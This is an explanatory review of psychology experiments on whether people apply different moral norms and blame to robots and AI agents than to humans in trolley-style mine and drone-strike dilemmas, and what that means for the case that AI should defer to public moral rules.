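# Do people apply different moral norms to machines and to humans?

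## How studies compare moral judgments of machines and of people

Since 2015 psychologists have run experiments on whether people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans. In many of these experiments, participants read about a runaway train that is about to kill four miners. Whoever is at the switch can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Some participants read that a repairman is at the switch, and others read that a repair robot is. The researchers compare what participants think the repairman or robot should do, and how harshly they judge him or it afterwards.

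Whether people apply different moral norms to machines and to humans matters to the case for deference. This is the argument that even people who care only about consequences should make AI follow the public's moral rules, because ignoring those rules would have worse consequences. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) point out that safer self-driving cars will not save lives if outraged consumers refuse to use them. The argument assumes that the public wants AI to obey rules that put something other than consequences first, and the experiments provide evidence about that assumption.

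### Consequences and rules

Consequentialist moral theories hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, judges consequences by their effect on welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians hold that breaking a promise is wrong because of how it will affect other people's happiness, rather than because the promise was made.

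A deontological norm is a rule, duty or right that forbids or requires an act even when breaking it would have better consequences. The usual example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) and elsewhere, is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs could save all five. If the killing has no other relevant effects, a consequentialist has to approve of it, but a norm against killing the innocent forbids it. In the most familiar deontological theories, the norm forbids the killing even if it would prevent five other murders, because each person's duty is to keep the norm, not to maximise how often people keep it.

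### The switch and the footbridge

The experimenters take their scenarios from philosophy. In a sacrificial dilemma, an agent can save several people only by an act that kills one. Philosophers have long compared two versions of this dilemma.

In the switch case, a trolley is running towards five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track where one person stands. That person's death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track next to a stranger and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. This plan depends on the stranger, because his body stops the trolley.

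Both cases trade one life for five, so a consequentialist who sees no further consequences treats them alike. Deontologists often distinguish them. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) asked why a bystander may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not take one patient's organs to save five. One answer is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending a death, even as a means to something good, but can permit an act whose fatal side effect is foreseen and not intended. Another answer distinguishes redirecting an existing threat from creating a new one. On either view, a deontologist can accept pulling the lever and reject the push. Experimenters nevertheless call sacrificing the one person the "utilitarian choice" in both cases, whatever someone's reasons for favouring it.

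### The standard experiment

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) is a convenient example because it prints its story in full and marks where the story is interrupted. Participants read the story on a screen, one paragraph at a time. Someone inspecting the rail controls of a coal mine sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train carries on, it will hit a wall and kill them. On the side rail it would slow down safely, but one miner is working there, wearing a headset against the noise of his power tool. Participants are randomly assigned to read about either a repairman or an advanced repair robot at the controls, and the rest of the text is the same.

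The story stops at the moment of decision. Participants answer yes or no to whether it is morally permissible for the agent to switch the train, and type a reason. They then read, again at random, either that the agent switched the train or that it did not. Finally, they rate how much blame the agent deserves on a slider from none to the most possible, and explain that answer too. Two agents and two choices make four groups, in what psychologists call a 2 × 2 design.

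Studies also differ in whether participants know the agent's choice when they answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, told participants the choice before collecting any ratings, including the rating of permissibility. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, used the mine story and never revealed a choice, so their participants judged a decision that was still open. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, knowing what the agent did may have influenced participants' view of what was permissible.

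These comparisons are between-subjects, meaning that each participant reads about one agent and the researchers compare the groups' averages. Participants in the robot group don't know that others are reading about a repairman, so they can't adjust their answers to look consistent or to make a point about robots. The design relies on random assignment to make the groups alike in everything else. Chen and Xie compared their groups' knowledge of AI, use of it and training in it, and found no sign of a difference. The drawback is that no participant judges both the robot and the man, so part of the difference between the averages could come from people using the slider differently when they have a robot in mind.

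In a within-subjects design, the same person judges both the machine and the human version. Because each person serves as their own baseline, researchers can detect small differences with fewer participants, but participants can see what is being compared. Researchers can also combine within-subjects and between-subjects designs. In the third experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every participant read both a switch and a footbridge dilemma.

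Some participants refuse to judge a robot at all. Komatsu and colleagues searched participants' typed explanations for those that rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, for example because it is just a robot, or shifted the blame to its designers. In their second experiment, 25.1% of the US participants who had read about a robot gave such an explanation, as did 18.7% of the Japanese. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis, so their averages for robots describe only people who are willing to judge one. Nobody is excluded from the human group for the same reason, so the two groups may be less alike than random assignment had made them.

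### Interactions between agent and action

Much of the debate depends on a statistical pattern called an interaction. An interaction between agent and action means that the difference between how people judge acting and not acting is larger for one agent than for the other, or runs in the opposite direction. The second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues provides an example. The agent can stop the train by opening a chute, but doing so kills one worker. The table gives the average blame assigned by Japanese and US participants combined.

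| Agent | Opened the chute | Did not open it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.2 | 14.3 | 26.9 |
| Robot | 42.4 | 23.7 | 18.7 |

Participants blamed a human and a robot about equally for opening the chute, but they blamed a robot 9.4 points more than a human for leaving it closed. The difference between these two gaps, called the interaction, is 8.2 points, which is statistically significant but small, at 0.15 standard deviations.

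A main effect, by contrast, is a difference that remains after averaging over the other factor. Averaged over both choices, these participants gave the robot 33.2 points of blame and the human 27.5. "People blame robots more" fits those averages but is misleading, because nearly all the extra blame fell on the robot that did nothing.

Researchers call it a human–robot asymmetry when the gap between blame for acting and blame for not acting differs between human and robot agents. The gap can differ in direction or only in size. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action but did the reverse for humans. In the chute experiment, people blamed both agents more for acting than for not acting, but the difference was smaller for the robot.

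### Permissible, right to do, wrong, blameworthy

Researchers have measured several distinct moral judgments: whether an act is permissible, whether the agent should do it, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserves.

A norm judgment is an answer about what an agent may or should do. People can give one before they know the agent's choice, because norms guide decisions that haven't been made yet. An act is permissible if no norm forbids it, and a person can think two options are permissible but still say the agent should take one of them. A wrongness judgment evaluates an intentional act, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as combining a norm judgment with a simple reaction of good or bad. A blame judgment rates how much blame the agent deserves for what it did or failed to do. Komatsu and colleagues explain that people who assign blame consider the norm and also whether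 the agent meant to break it, could have avoided breaking it, and had good reasons for acting as it did.

A participant who reads about the repairman might think he is permitted to divert the train, because four lives are at stake and the death on the side rail is a side effect. She might also think he should not divert it, because it would be better not to endanger the single miner, who was safe. If she then learns that he did divert it, she might blame him very little, since he had seconds to decide and was trying to save four people. These answers are consistent, but researchers would count her as a supporter of the sacrifice if they asked only whether it was permitted, and as an opponent if they asked only what he should do.

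Real participants do give split answers. Chen and Xie asked 1,002 US adults both norm questions, dividing them among four versions of the mine story. Of these, 626 said that diverting the train was permissible and that the agent should do it, and 244 rejected both statements. Another 43 answered as the imagined participant does, calling the act permissible but not what the agent should do. The remaining 89 called it impermissible but said that the agent should do it. Chen and Xie suggest that this answer need not be a mistake, because the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. These 89 make up more than a quarter of those who called the diversion impermissible, and a researcher who took "impermissible" to mean "against the sacrifice" would misclassify them.

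The choice of question also matters because some questions assume more about a machine than others. People can say what a robot should do if they suppose only that it can follow a rule, but to blame it for a deliberate choice, they have to suppose that it can weigh conflicting reasons and decide for itself. In the chute experiment, 4.6% of participants rejected the robot as a target of judgment when explaining their answer about permissibility, and 18.2% did so when explaining their blame. Bonnefon and colleagues note that people may also answer differently when researchers ask what a self-driving car should do and when they ask what people, as passengers, would prefer it to do.

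### Three comparisons

The summary "people want robots to be utilitarian" can refer to at least three different findings, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

1. *People judge a machine differently from a human for the same act.* In the switch experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 195 students gave an AI program an average of 44 points of blame out of 100 and a railway worker 32. It made no detectable difference whether the agent had pulled the lever, and there was no interaction. The students were harsher on the machine, but their ratings give no sign that they wanted a different choice from it.

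2. *People judge acting differently from not acting, for one and the same agent.* When Zhang and colleagues gave 194 other students the footbridge case, the average rating of permissibility was 38 for pushing the person and 63 for refraining. Whether a human or an AI program did the pushing made no detectable difference. This is a finding about pushing people off bridges, and it would have come out much the same with no machine in the study.

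3. *Most people favour the sacrifice, or most oppose it.* Of the participants whom Chen and Xie asked about a robot, with no mention of its programmers, 78.7% said that it should divert the train. On its own the figure looks like a demand for utilitarian machines. But 73.1% of those who read about the repairman said the same of him, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Changing the dilemma can alter one of these findings but not another. In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, Chu and Liu (2023) asked participants about norms in one study and about decisions already made in another, using both the switch and footbridge dilemmas. In the switch case, participants applied similar norms to humans and robots, and favoured the sacrifice for both. In the footbridge case, fewer participants thought a human should act than thought a robot should.

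A developer who defers to the public needs to know what people want the machine to do, even if they would want something different from a human repairman. The overall share of respondents who favor an action therefore matters most to the case for deference. The comparison with humans becomes important when nobody has asked about the machine and the developer has to guess from the rules people apply to one another.

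## The view that machines are expected to sacrifice one person to save several

If people expect a machine to sacrifice one person to save several, developers who defer to the public will build a fairly consequentialist machine. Consequentialists would then give up little by accepting the case for deference. The main evidence that people do expect this comes from the first published comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots, which Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*

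### The 2015 experiments

Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with the mine story, describing the robot as an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". In the first, 157 people were asked whether diverting the train was permissible, and 65% said yes for the repairman and 78% for the robot. The p-value was .08, meaning that if people judged the two alike, a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

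In the second experiment, 159 people learned what the agent had done. They said whether the choice was morally wrong and rated how much blame the agent deserved.

| Agent and choice | Called the choice wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human diverted the train | 49% | 59.9 |
| Human did not divert it | 15% | 11.7 |
| Robot diverted the train | 13% | 39.7 |
| Robot did not divert it | 30% | 29.2 |

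Participants' judgments of wrongness are the best evidence for the view. Nearly half condemned the repairman for sacrificing one miner to save four, but only about one in eight condemned the robot for it. When the agent let the four miners die, twice as many people condemned the robot as the repairman. Participants judged acting to be worse than not acting for the repairman, but better for the robot.

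Blame also depended much more on the agent's choice when the agent was human. Participants gave the human 48.2 points more blame for acting than for not acting, but gave the robot only 10.5 points more, an interaction of 37.7 points. About half of this interaction arises because participants blamed the robot 20.2 points less than the human for diverting the train, and the rest because they blamed it 17.5 points more for leaving the train alone. Averaged over both choices, the two agents received almost the same blame, 35.8 points for the human and 34.5 for the robot.

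A separate team, Hristova and Grinberg, obtained partly similar results in the same year. In *Should Robots Kill?*, they gave 159 people a story about a runaway trolley in a metal plant. Depending on the version, the agent who could stop it was a man, a humanoid robot from 2050 that thinks and feels as people do, or an automated control system. After reading that the agent had killed one worker to save five, participants rated the act from 1 ("not permissible at all") to 7 ("it is mandatory"). The average was 3.7 for the man and 4.5 for each machine.

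Before revealing the agent's choice, Hristova and Grinberg also asked participants what the agent should do. 70% said the man should make the sacrifice, 76% said the humanoid robot should, and 80% said the automated system should, but these differences could be due to chance. The experiment offers some support for the idea that people give machines more licence to make the sacrifice. However, no participant read about an agent that did nothing, so the experiment can't show whether people blame machines more than humans for failing to make it.

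### Comparing the robot with the human, and with itself

In the 2015 study, participants blamed the robot more than the human for not diverting the train (29.2 points against 11.7). But they blamed the robot more for diverting the train (39.7) than for not diverting it. Summaries of the study often confuse these two comparisons.

Malle and Scheutz blur this distinction in their 2016 paper when they describe the earlier study as finding that people blame robots more for inaction than for action. Zhang and colleagues describe the results more accurately when they write that robots received almost as much blame for refraining as for acting.

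If participants had firmly expected the robot to divert the train, they should have blamed it more for standing by than for acting. Their answers about wrongness lean that way, with 30% calling the robot's inaction wrong and 13% calling its action wrong, but most participants did not call either choice wrong. The results are good evidence that participants allowed the robot to make the sacrifice more readily than they allowed the man to, but much weaker evidence that they demanded it.

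### How well the 2015 result holds up

The difference in permissibility was already marginal, and it shrank when Komatsu and colleagues, including Malle and Scheutz, reanalysed answers from 127 of the original participants, presumably leaving out those who refused to judge a robot at all. In this group, 65.4% found the action permissible for the human and 73.5% for the robot (p = .36). The team also gave a Japanese translation of the story to 503 people in Japan. The gap there was about as wide, 54.8% against 64.7%, but it was statistically significant in the larger sample.

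In the United States, however, later evidence goes against this view. Chen and Xie found that the same share of people, 71.1%, thought the diversion permissible for the repairman and for the robot. Malle and Scheutz's own later replications also found no difference in norms.

The wrongness answers have not replicated well either, although they include the most striking figures in favour of the view, the 49% and the 13%. In 2016 Malle and Scheutz wrote that their more recent studies had usually failed to reproduce the wrongness pattern, or had reproduced it only weakly. In one of the three experiments they reported that year, 24% of participants called a mechanical robot's inaction wrong and 18% called its action wrong. For the human, the figures were 20% for inaction and 25% for action. The differences are in the same direction as in 2015, but they are a fraction of the size and could easily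 be due to chance.

The small sample is probably part of the explanation. If the 159 participants were split evenly over the four combinations of agent and choice, each group had about 40 people, and the difference between 30% and 15% was only six people. A small study can also detect an interaction only if its estimate happens to be large, so first reports tend to overstate effects. Komatsu and colleagues note that the interaction in blame averaged 0.25 standard deviations over a series of studies with more than 3,000 US participants. By the usual calculation, an experiment with 159 participants has about a one-in-three chance of detecting an interaction that small, and it would need about 500 for a four-in-five chance.

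When participants in the 2015 study judged both agents, their answers depended partly on which one they judged first. Malle and Scheutz later reported that the order affected judgments of humans as well as robots.

Another worry is that participants who reject the robot as a target of blame often set the slider to zero. If they do so whatever the robot does, they narrow the gap between its two averages, which could look like greater tolerance of the sacrifice. But this can't account for the whole result. Even if a third of the participants judging the robot had answered zero, the gap among the rest would have been only about 16 points, compared with 48 for the human. Zeros also can't explain why the robot's inaction drew more blame than the man's, since they lower the average.

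Finally, both experiments used a single story, in which one machine operates one switch, so they can't show whether people were responding to robots in general or to this robot and this wording. The next set of experiments gave reason to suspect that both the choice of robot and the wording may have affected the results.

### Mechanical and humanlike robots

The 2015 story did not describe the robot's appearance, so participants could have imagined something like R2-D2 or a machine that looked almost like the repairman. Malle and Scheutz therefore had an artist draw four agents: a stationary AI, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a man. Participants who saw the mechanical robot read the same text as those who saw the humanoid one, so only the picture could make a difference.

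In their first experiment, with 633 people, Malle and Scheutz also varied the wording. Half of the participants read about a decision to "switch the train onto the side rail", which was the neutral wording, and the others read about a decision to "direct the train toward the single miner". With the neutral wording, participants gave the man 47.9 points of blame for acting and 27.8 for not acting. They gave the mechanical robot less blame for acting (24.0) than for not acting (31.4). The interaction was statistically significant. The humanoid robot and the AI, like the man, received more blame for acting.

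When the wording drew attention to the victim, the difference between the man and the mechanical robot disappeared. If a few words about the miner can remove the effect, the public probably doesn't have a settled belief that machines should sacrifice one person to save several. The effect of wording also complicates comparisons between studies, because Chen and Xie described the diversion in their questions as directing the train toward the single miner.

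Malle and Scheutz report that the second experiment, with 941 participants, failed to replicate the first. People blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for not acting. In the third experiment, 423 people read the chute version of the story, and some of them also saw a drawing.

The table gives the blame for acting minus the blame for not acting in each experiment, so a negative number means more blame for not acting. The last row comes from the Japanese version of the switch story.

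| Experiment | Human | Robot | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, second experiment, text only | 48.2 | 10.5 | 37.7 |
| 2016, first experiment, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 20.1 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
| 2016, second experiment, mechanical robot | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 2016, third experiment, text only | 30.7 | 0 | 30.7 |
| 2016, third experiment, mechanical robot | 17.7 | −5.1 | 22.8 |
| Japan, 2021, text only | 16.3 | 5.9 | 10.4 |

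The gap is larger for the human in every row, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be pure chance, even though several of these interactions are not statistically significant on their own. For example, Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of .031 for the text-only comparison in the third experiment, which matches their test statistic only if the test was one-sided. The usual two-sided value would be about .06.

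The robot's own gap is much less consistent. People blamed the robot more for not acting than for acting in only two of the six rows, and both times they were looking at a drawing of a mechanical robot. The margins were 7.4 and 5.1 points, based on small groups. These experiments support the idea that people object less to the sacrifice when the agent is a robot, but give little support to the idea that they blame a robot more for holding back.

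Malle and Scheutz conclude that the asymmetry appears only for mechanical-looking robots. They suggest that the drawing of the mechanical robot may have made people think of a machine that is more rational than a person and less troubled by guilt or reputation. The mechanical robot differed significantly from the man and the humanoid robot did not, but showing that appearance matters requires a significant difference between the two robots. In the first experiment, the humanoid robot received 10.3 points more blame for acting than for not acting, and the mechanical robot received 7.4 points less, but the difference between the robots was not statistically significant (p = .11).

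Hristova and Grinberg's results also conflict with the idea that people hold humanlike robots to human standards. Their participants gave the humanoid robot an average of 2.4 points of blame out of 7 for making the sacrifice and the man 3.1, though that difference was not quite significant either. The robot was described as identical to a human in everything but its materials, so if the idea were right, it should have been the kind of robot most likely to be blamed as much as the man.

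In the first 2016 experiment, participants also rated how trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and well liked the agent was, and they rated agents who diverted the train more highly than agents who did not. Even the human repairman, whom they blamed more for intervening, seemed more intelligent and trustworthy to them when he did. They would have preferred to work with the repairman who acted, so blame ratings alone are a poor guide to what people want from an agent.

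### Eerie robots

A second line of research starts from the uncanny valley, the unease many people feel at robots that look almost human. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, tested whether this unease carries over to moral judgment. They showed each participant one of four faces: a man; Honda's plainly robotic Asimo; Sonny, the android from the film *I, Robot*; and "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. Next to the face, participants read several dilemmas in which the agent, depending on the version, either sacrificed one person to save several or refused to. They rated how moral each decision was, from 1 to 7.

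The first study had 150 participants in a temporary laboratory in a Finnish public library, and the second had 398 online. In both, participants rated decisions by Sonny and iClooney as less moral than the same decisions by the man or Asimo, by an average of about 0.4 points in the second study. They judged the man and the plainly robotic Asimo similarly.

In the larger study, the robots did not get more credit than the man for making the sacrifice, which is the comparison that matters for the 2015 result. Participants rated refusing to kill about 1.1 points higher than killing to save more people, and this preference did not vary detectably among the four agents (p = .64). They rated the eerie robots lower for either choice. In the first study the preference varied slightly among the agents, mainly because of Asimo, but Laakasuo and colleagues warn against reading much into this because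 each group had only about 19 people.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) repeated the test with full-body photographs of a man and four real robots. This time the 624 participants rated the two creepiest robots lower than the man or a more likeable robot for sacrificing one person, and higher for refusing. For making the sacrifice, the man scored 0.36 points higher than the creepy robots, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = .05).

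This is the opposite of the 2015 pattern, in which the robot had more freedom to sacrifice than the man. It also doesn't fit the idea that people relax the rules for machines that look like machines. The result came mainly from a robot that Laakasuo describes as very mechanical-looking, rather than from the creepiest of the four, a very humanlike android. Participants rated the mechanical-looking robot's sacrifices lowest and its refusals highest.

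Laakasuo suggests several reasons why his results conflict with those of Malle and Scheutz. They measured how much blame an agent deserved, while he measured how moral the decision was. They also used drawings, while he used photographs. Finally, their switch dilemma is milder than his dilemmas, which included the footbridge and others in which the agent is personally involved in the killing. He thinks this last difference is the most important, but none of the experiments varied these features one at a time, so his explanation remains a guess.

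The 2023 result is fragile. Laakasuo did not predict in his preregistration that people would rate creepy robots higher for refusing. In a second study, 221 library visitors saw computer-generated faces ranging from human to robot, and neither the face nor the decision had a detectable effect. He takes this to mean that only photorealistic images produce the effect. He may be right, since earlier research had also failed to find an uncanny valley with these faces, but a sample of 221 could also miss an effect as small as the one in the first study.

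One finding from the photograph study does give some support to the original view. Before the dilemmas, participants rated how moral each agent looked. When the agent sacrificed someone, they rated the man's decision further below his initial score than they rated the robots' decisions below theirs. Laakasuo reads this as a sign that people least expect the sacrifice from a human. But the man also started with the highest score, so his rating had more room to drop. And what people expect an agent to do is different from what they think it ought to do.

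### The robots people imagine

Most experiments in this field include no picture of the robot, so participants have to imagine it. If a mechanical appearance produced the 2015 result, people who imagined a mechanical robot should show the pattern most strongly.

After the moral questions in their chute experiment, Komatsu and colleagues showed participants in the robot groups six pictures of robots and asked which came closest to the one they had imagined. All of the Japanese participants and 90.3% of the Americans chose a picture. Japanese participants chose two of the more machine-like robots more often than Americans did. The difference between blame for the robot's inaction and blame for the human's was also somewhat larger among Japanese participants (0.42 standard deviations) than among Americans (0.24). Malle and Scheutz's account predicts a difference in this direction, but the pattern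 of blame did not differ significantly between the two countries.

Within the samples, Komatsu and colleagues found no link between the robot people said they had imagined and either their norm judgments or their blame judgments. Participants were recalling a mental image after the fact, and some may have just picked a robot they liked the look of, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. But Malle and Scheutz proposed a strong dependence on appearance, with the asymmetry present for one kind of robot and absent for the other. The picture choices show no sign of such a dependence, the direct comparison of Malle and Scheutz's two drawings was inconclusive, and when Laakasuo used photographs, people gave a mechanical-looking robot less licence to sacrifice someone than they gave a man. Appearance can probably shift these judgments a little, but no one has shown that imagining a more mechanical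 robot reliably makes people more willing to let it kill one person to save several.

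## The view that the norms are the same and only blame for inaction differs

The team that ran the 2015 experiments no longer holds that people have different norms for robots. In *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues report that norms for humans and robots were broadly similar across thirteen studies. They still found a difference in blame, but only for inaction, where people blamed humans less than robots.

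This revises the main claim of the 2015 paper by Malle and colleagues, stated in its title as "People Apply Different Moral Norms to Human and Robot Agents". In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz had already concluded from three studies of a drone strike that people apply the same norms to humans and artificial agents but blame them differently.

People can hold machines and humans to the same norms but blame them differently, because blame also depends on how far people excuse the agent. If the norms are the same, a developer who defers to the public can find out what it wants from a machine by asking what a person should do. But the public outrage that worries Bonnefon and colleagues comes after a machine has made its choice, and blame is a closer measure of that outrage than norms are. People could still be angrier at a machine that follows the shared norms than at a person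 who does the same.

### A narrower claim about blame

Malle and Scheutz reported in 2016 that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction. Later studies rarely found this full reversal, and the claim became more modest. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) summarize the later work as showing that people blame a robot more than a human for inaction and often blame the two about equally for action. This version doesn't compare blame for a robot's inaction with blame for its action.

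The table shows how the results changed. Each figure is the robot's average blame rating minus the human's, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a positive number means people blamed the robot more.

| Experiment | Agent acted | Agent did not act |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, switch | −20.2 | +17.5 |
| 2016, first experiment, mechanical robot, neutral wording | −23.9 | +3.6 |
| Japan, 2021, switch | −2.0 | +8.4 |
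| Japan and US, 2021, chute | +1.2 | +9.4 |

In the two older experiments, participants were lenient towards a robot that made the sacrifice. In 2016 this leniency accounted for nearly all of the asymmetry. The leniency was absent from the two 2021 experiments, which had more than 100 people for each combination of agent and choice, compared with about 40 in 2015. Participants in 2021 still gave 8 or 9 points of extra blame to a robot that did not act (0.30 standard deviations in the Japanese switch experiment and 0.36 in the chute experiment).

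In the larger experiments, people did not give the robot more blame for acting. This counts against the explanation that they simply give higher blame ratings when they have a machine in mind, since that should have raised blame for acting too.

### What differed between Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues designed their two experiments to test which of these judgments depend on culture. They expected Japanese and US participants to differ in their willingness to judge a robot at all and in the norms they set for it. They expected the pattern of blame to be the same, because assigning blame depends on working out causes and intentions, which people do in similar ways across cultures.

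The results supported the first prediction. In the switch experiment, 16.3% of the Japanese participants who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment, compared with an average of 32.0% in three earlier US studies. In the chute experiment, which the team ran in both countries at once, the difference appeared only when participants explained their blame, with 16.7% of the Japanese and 23.8% of the Americans rejecting the robot.

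The prediction about norms came from earlier research in which people in Japan were somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person for several. One proposed reason is that Japanese people tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives, which makes sacrificing another person less acceptable. A robot has no such relationships, so Komatsu and colleagues expected Japanese participants to find the sacrifice more acceptable from a robot than from a human. As predicted, 50.6% of Japanese participants in the chute experiment said it was permissible for the robot to open the chute, compared with 39.7% for the human. Americans judged the two about equally, at 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. The difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = .04).

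The claim that the norms are the same therefore fits the Americans better than the Japanese. Japanese participants gave the robot more freedom than the human in both experiments, by about 11 points in the chute experiment and 10 in the switch experiment. A Japanese developer who relied on the norms for humans would conclude that most people forbid a robot to open the chute, when participants were in fact evenly split.

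The difference between the two countries is less certain. The Japanese participants in the chute experiment were students, averaging 21 years old, and the Americans were online workers averaging 37. Age alone probably does not explain the Japanese gap, because the first Japanese sample was much older and showed nearly the same gap. The American figure is less stable. The original US participants favoured the robot by 8 points, and those in the chute experiment favoured the human by 2, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Participants in Chen and Xie's later US sample judged the sacrifice equally permissible for both agents, which suggests that the American gap is small or absent.

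The pattern of blame was similar in the two countries, as predicted. Americans gave more blame overall, 36.5 points compared with 26.6 in Japan, and especially to an agent that opened the chute. The Americans' extra blame for a robot that left it closed was not statistically significant on its own. Komatsu and colleagues point out that the US sample was 40% smaller than the Japanese one, and that two earlier US datasets using the same story, one unpublished, had shown larger effects of 0.43 and 0.42 standard deviations.

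They also looked separately at participants who had called opening the chute permissible and then learned that the agent left it closed. These participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, or 0.53 standard deviations, with little difference between the countries. Because these participants had all given the same answer about the norm, this is the paper's best evidence that blame can differ even when the norm is the same.

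Even so, Komatsu and colleagues go too far in assuming that these participants thought that failing to act broke a norm. People can think an act is permissible without thinking it is required. Participants who read about the robot may have been more likely to think that it had to open the chute, and a yes-or-no question about permissibility can't measure that.

### The drone-strike studies

Participants in the drone-strike studies did say what the agent should do. In the scenario, taken from the film *Eye in the Sky*, the military is about to fire a missile at terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. Military and legal commanders approve the strike. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the final decision whether to launch the missile and risk killing the child, or cancel the strike and risk the bombing.

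In the second and third studies, participants said what the agent should do before they learned its choice. Of those who read about the pilot, 83.0% said he should launch, compared with 83.1% for the AI and 80.0% for the drone. These results, based on more than 1,000 answers, are good evidence that people set the same standard for all three. They also count against the idea that people want machines in particular to sacrifice one for the good of many, since participants wanted the human to take the same risk with the child's life.

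Blame, however, did differ between the pilot and the artificial agents. In the first study, with 720 participants, people generally blamed an agent more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but the gap was about 14 points larger for the pilot than for the two artificial agents. In the second study, which compared the pilot only with the AI, the gap was about 19 points larger for the pilot. These differences, of 0.22 and 0.26 standard deviations, are about as large as the average difference in the mine experiments.

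The finding that humans get less blame for inaction does not, however, extend to every dilemma. In the mine dilemma, people blame a human less than a robot for holding back. In the first drone study, they blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike, by 0.28 standard deviations, and slightly less for launching it. Judgments of wrongness followed the same pattern. Cancelling was called wrong by 26% for the pilot and 20% for the artificial agents, and launching by 15% for the pilot and 28% for the artificial agents. Cancelling an approved strike may not count as inaction in the ordinary sense, because the pilot has to go against his commanders.

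These averages also leave out people who denied that the artificial agent could make moral decisions. In the first study, Malle and colleagues excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone for this reason.

### Sympathy for a human who faces an impossible choice

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the result in the mine dilemma may have more to do with how people judge humans than with how they judge robots. People understand why a man would be reluctant to kill someone, even to save four others, so they blame him less. They may not understand a robot's refusal in the same way. Chen and Xie, who summarize the 2025 studies, call this reduction in blame for humans "empathic mitigation".

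The explanation is plausible, but it needs an extra assumption. The repairman faces the same dilemma whether he diverts the train or not, so sympathy for his position should reduce his blame in both cases. In the larger experiments, his blame was reduced only when he failed to act. The explanation therefore works only if people find it easier to sympathise with someone who can't bring himself to kill than with someone who kills to save others. That may well be true, but the blame ratings can't establish it.

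The ratings also can't show whether people are excusing the human or demanding more of the robot. If participants think that a robot calculates quickly and never panics, they would see less excuse for its failure to act and would blame it more than the man, even if they felt no special sympathy for him. Komatsu and colleagues didn't measure sympathy or try to change it, so their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

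According to a simple version of the sympathy account, people withhold sympathy from robots because robots feel nothing, so people who think robots feel more should treat them more like humans. On a scale from 1 to 10, their Japanese participants rated robots' capacity for fear, pain and joy at 3.45 on average, and their American participants rated it at 2.17. Yet the extra blame for the robot's inaction was, if anything, larger in Japan. This is only weak evidence against the account, since 3.45 is still a low score and the samples differed in other ways.

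*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, an early draft by Scheutz and Malle, reports another indirect test. They changed the mine story so that the train slows down because it hits the single miner, which makes his death a means of saving the others. Each of the 199 participants judged both a man and a robot, one after the other. For the first agent they judged, participants gave an average of 41.6 points of blame for acting and 21.5 for not acting, with no detectable difference between the man and the robot.

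If people excuse a human because his choice is terrible, they should have excused him here too, where the choice is arguably worse. But the sample was probably too small to settle the matter. Scheutz and Malle had also added phrases about saving the four miners, so the story differed in more than its structure.

Participants were more likely to call it wrong for the man not to act when they judged him after the robot (35%) than when they judged him first (14%). Scheutz and Malle speculate that a human who does nothing looks worse to people who have just read about a passive machine. If so, people's leniency towards a human depends on what they compare him with. But each of these groups had only about 50 people, and they judged wrongness, not blame.

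The drone-strike results are harder to explain by sympathy. A pilot who cancels a strike because a child might die should be as easy to understand as a repairman who won't send a train towards a miner, yet participants blamed the pilot more than the machines. If sympathy reduces blame for the repairman, something else must outweigh it in the drone strike.

### Justification by a chain of command

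Malle and colleagues explain the drone results by the pilot's place in the military hierarchy. His commanders have approved the strike, so if he launches he can say he was following orders, and if he cancels he has gone against his commanders. People may see an autonomous machine as less bound by this hierarchy, in which case the approval neither excuses it for launching nor counts against it for cancelling.

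Malle and colleagues tested this explanation in their third study, with 556 participants, by making the machine seem less independent and the human more so. For the machine, they removed the word "autonomous" from every mention of the drone except the first. The asymmetry between pilot and drone fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. They take this to mean that people see the drone as more a part of the command structure when its autonomy is emphasized less. But they do not report a test of whether 0.11 differs from the 0.22 of the first study, and with samples of this size the drop could be due to chance.

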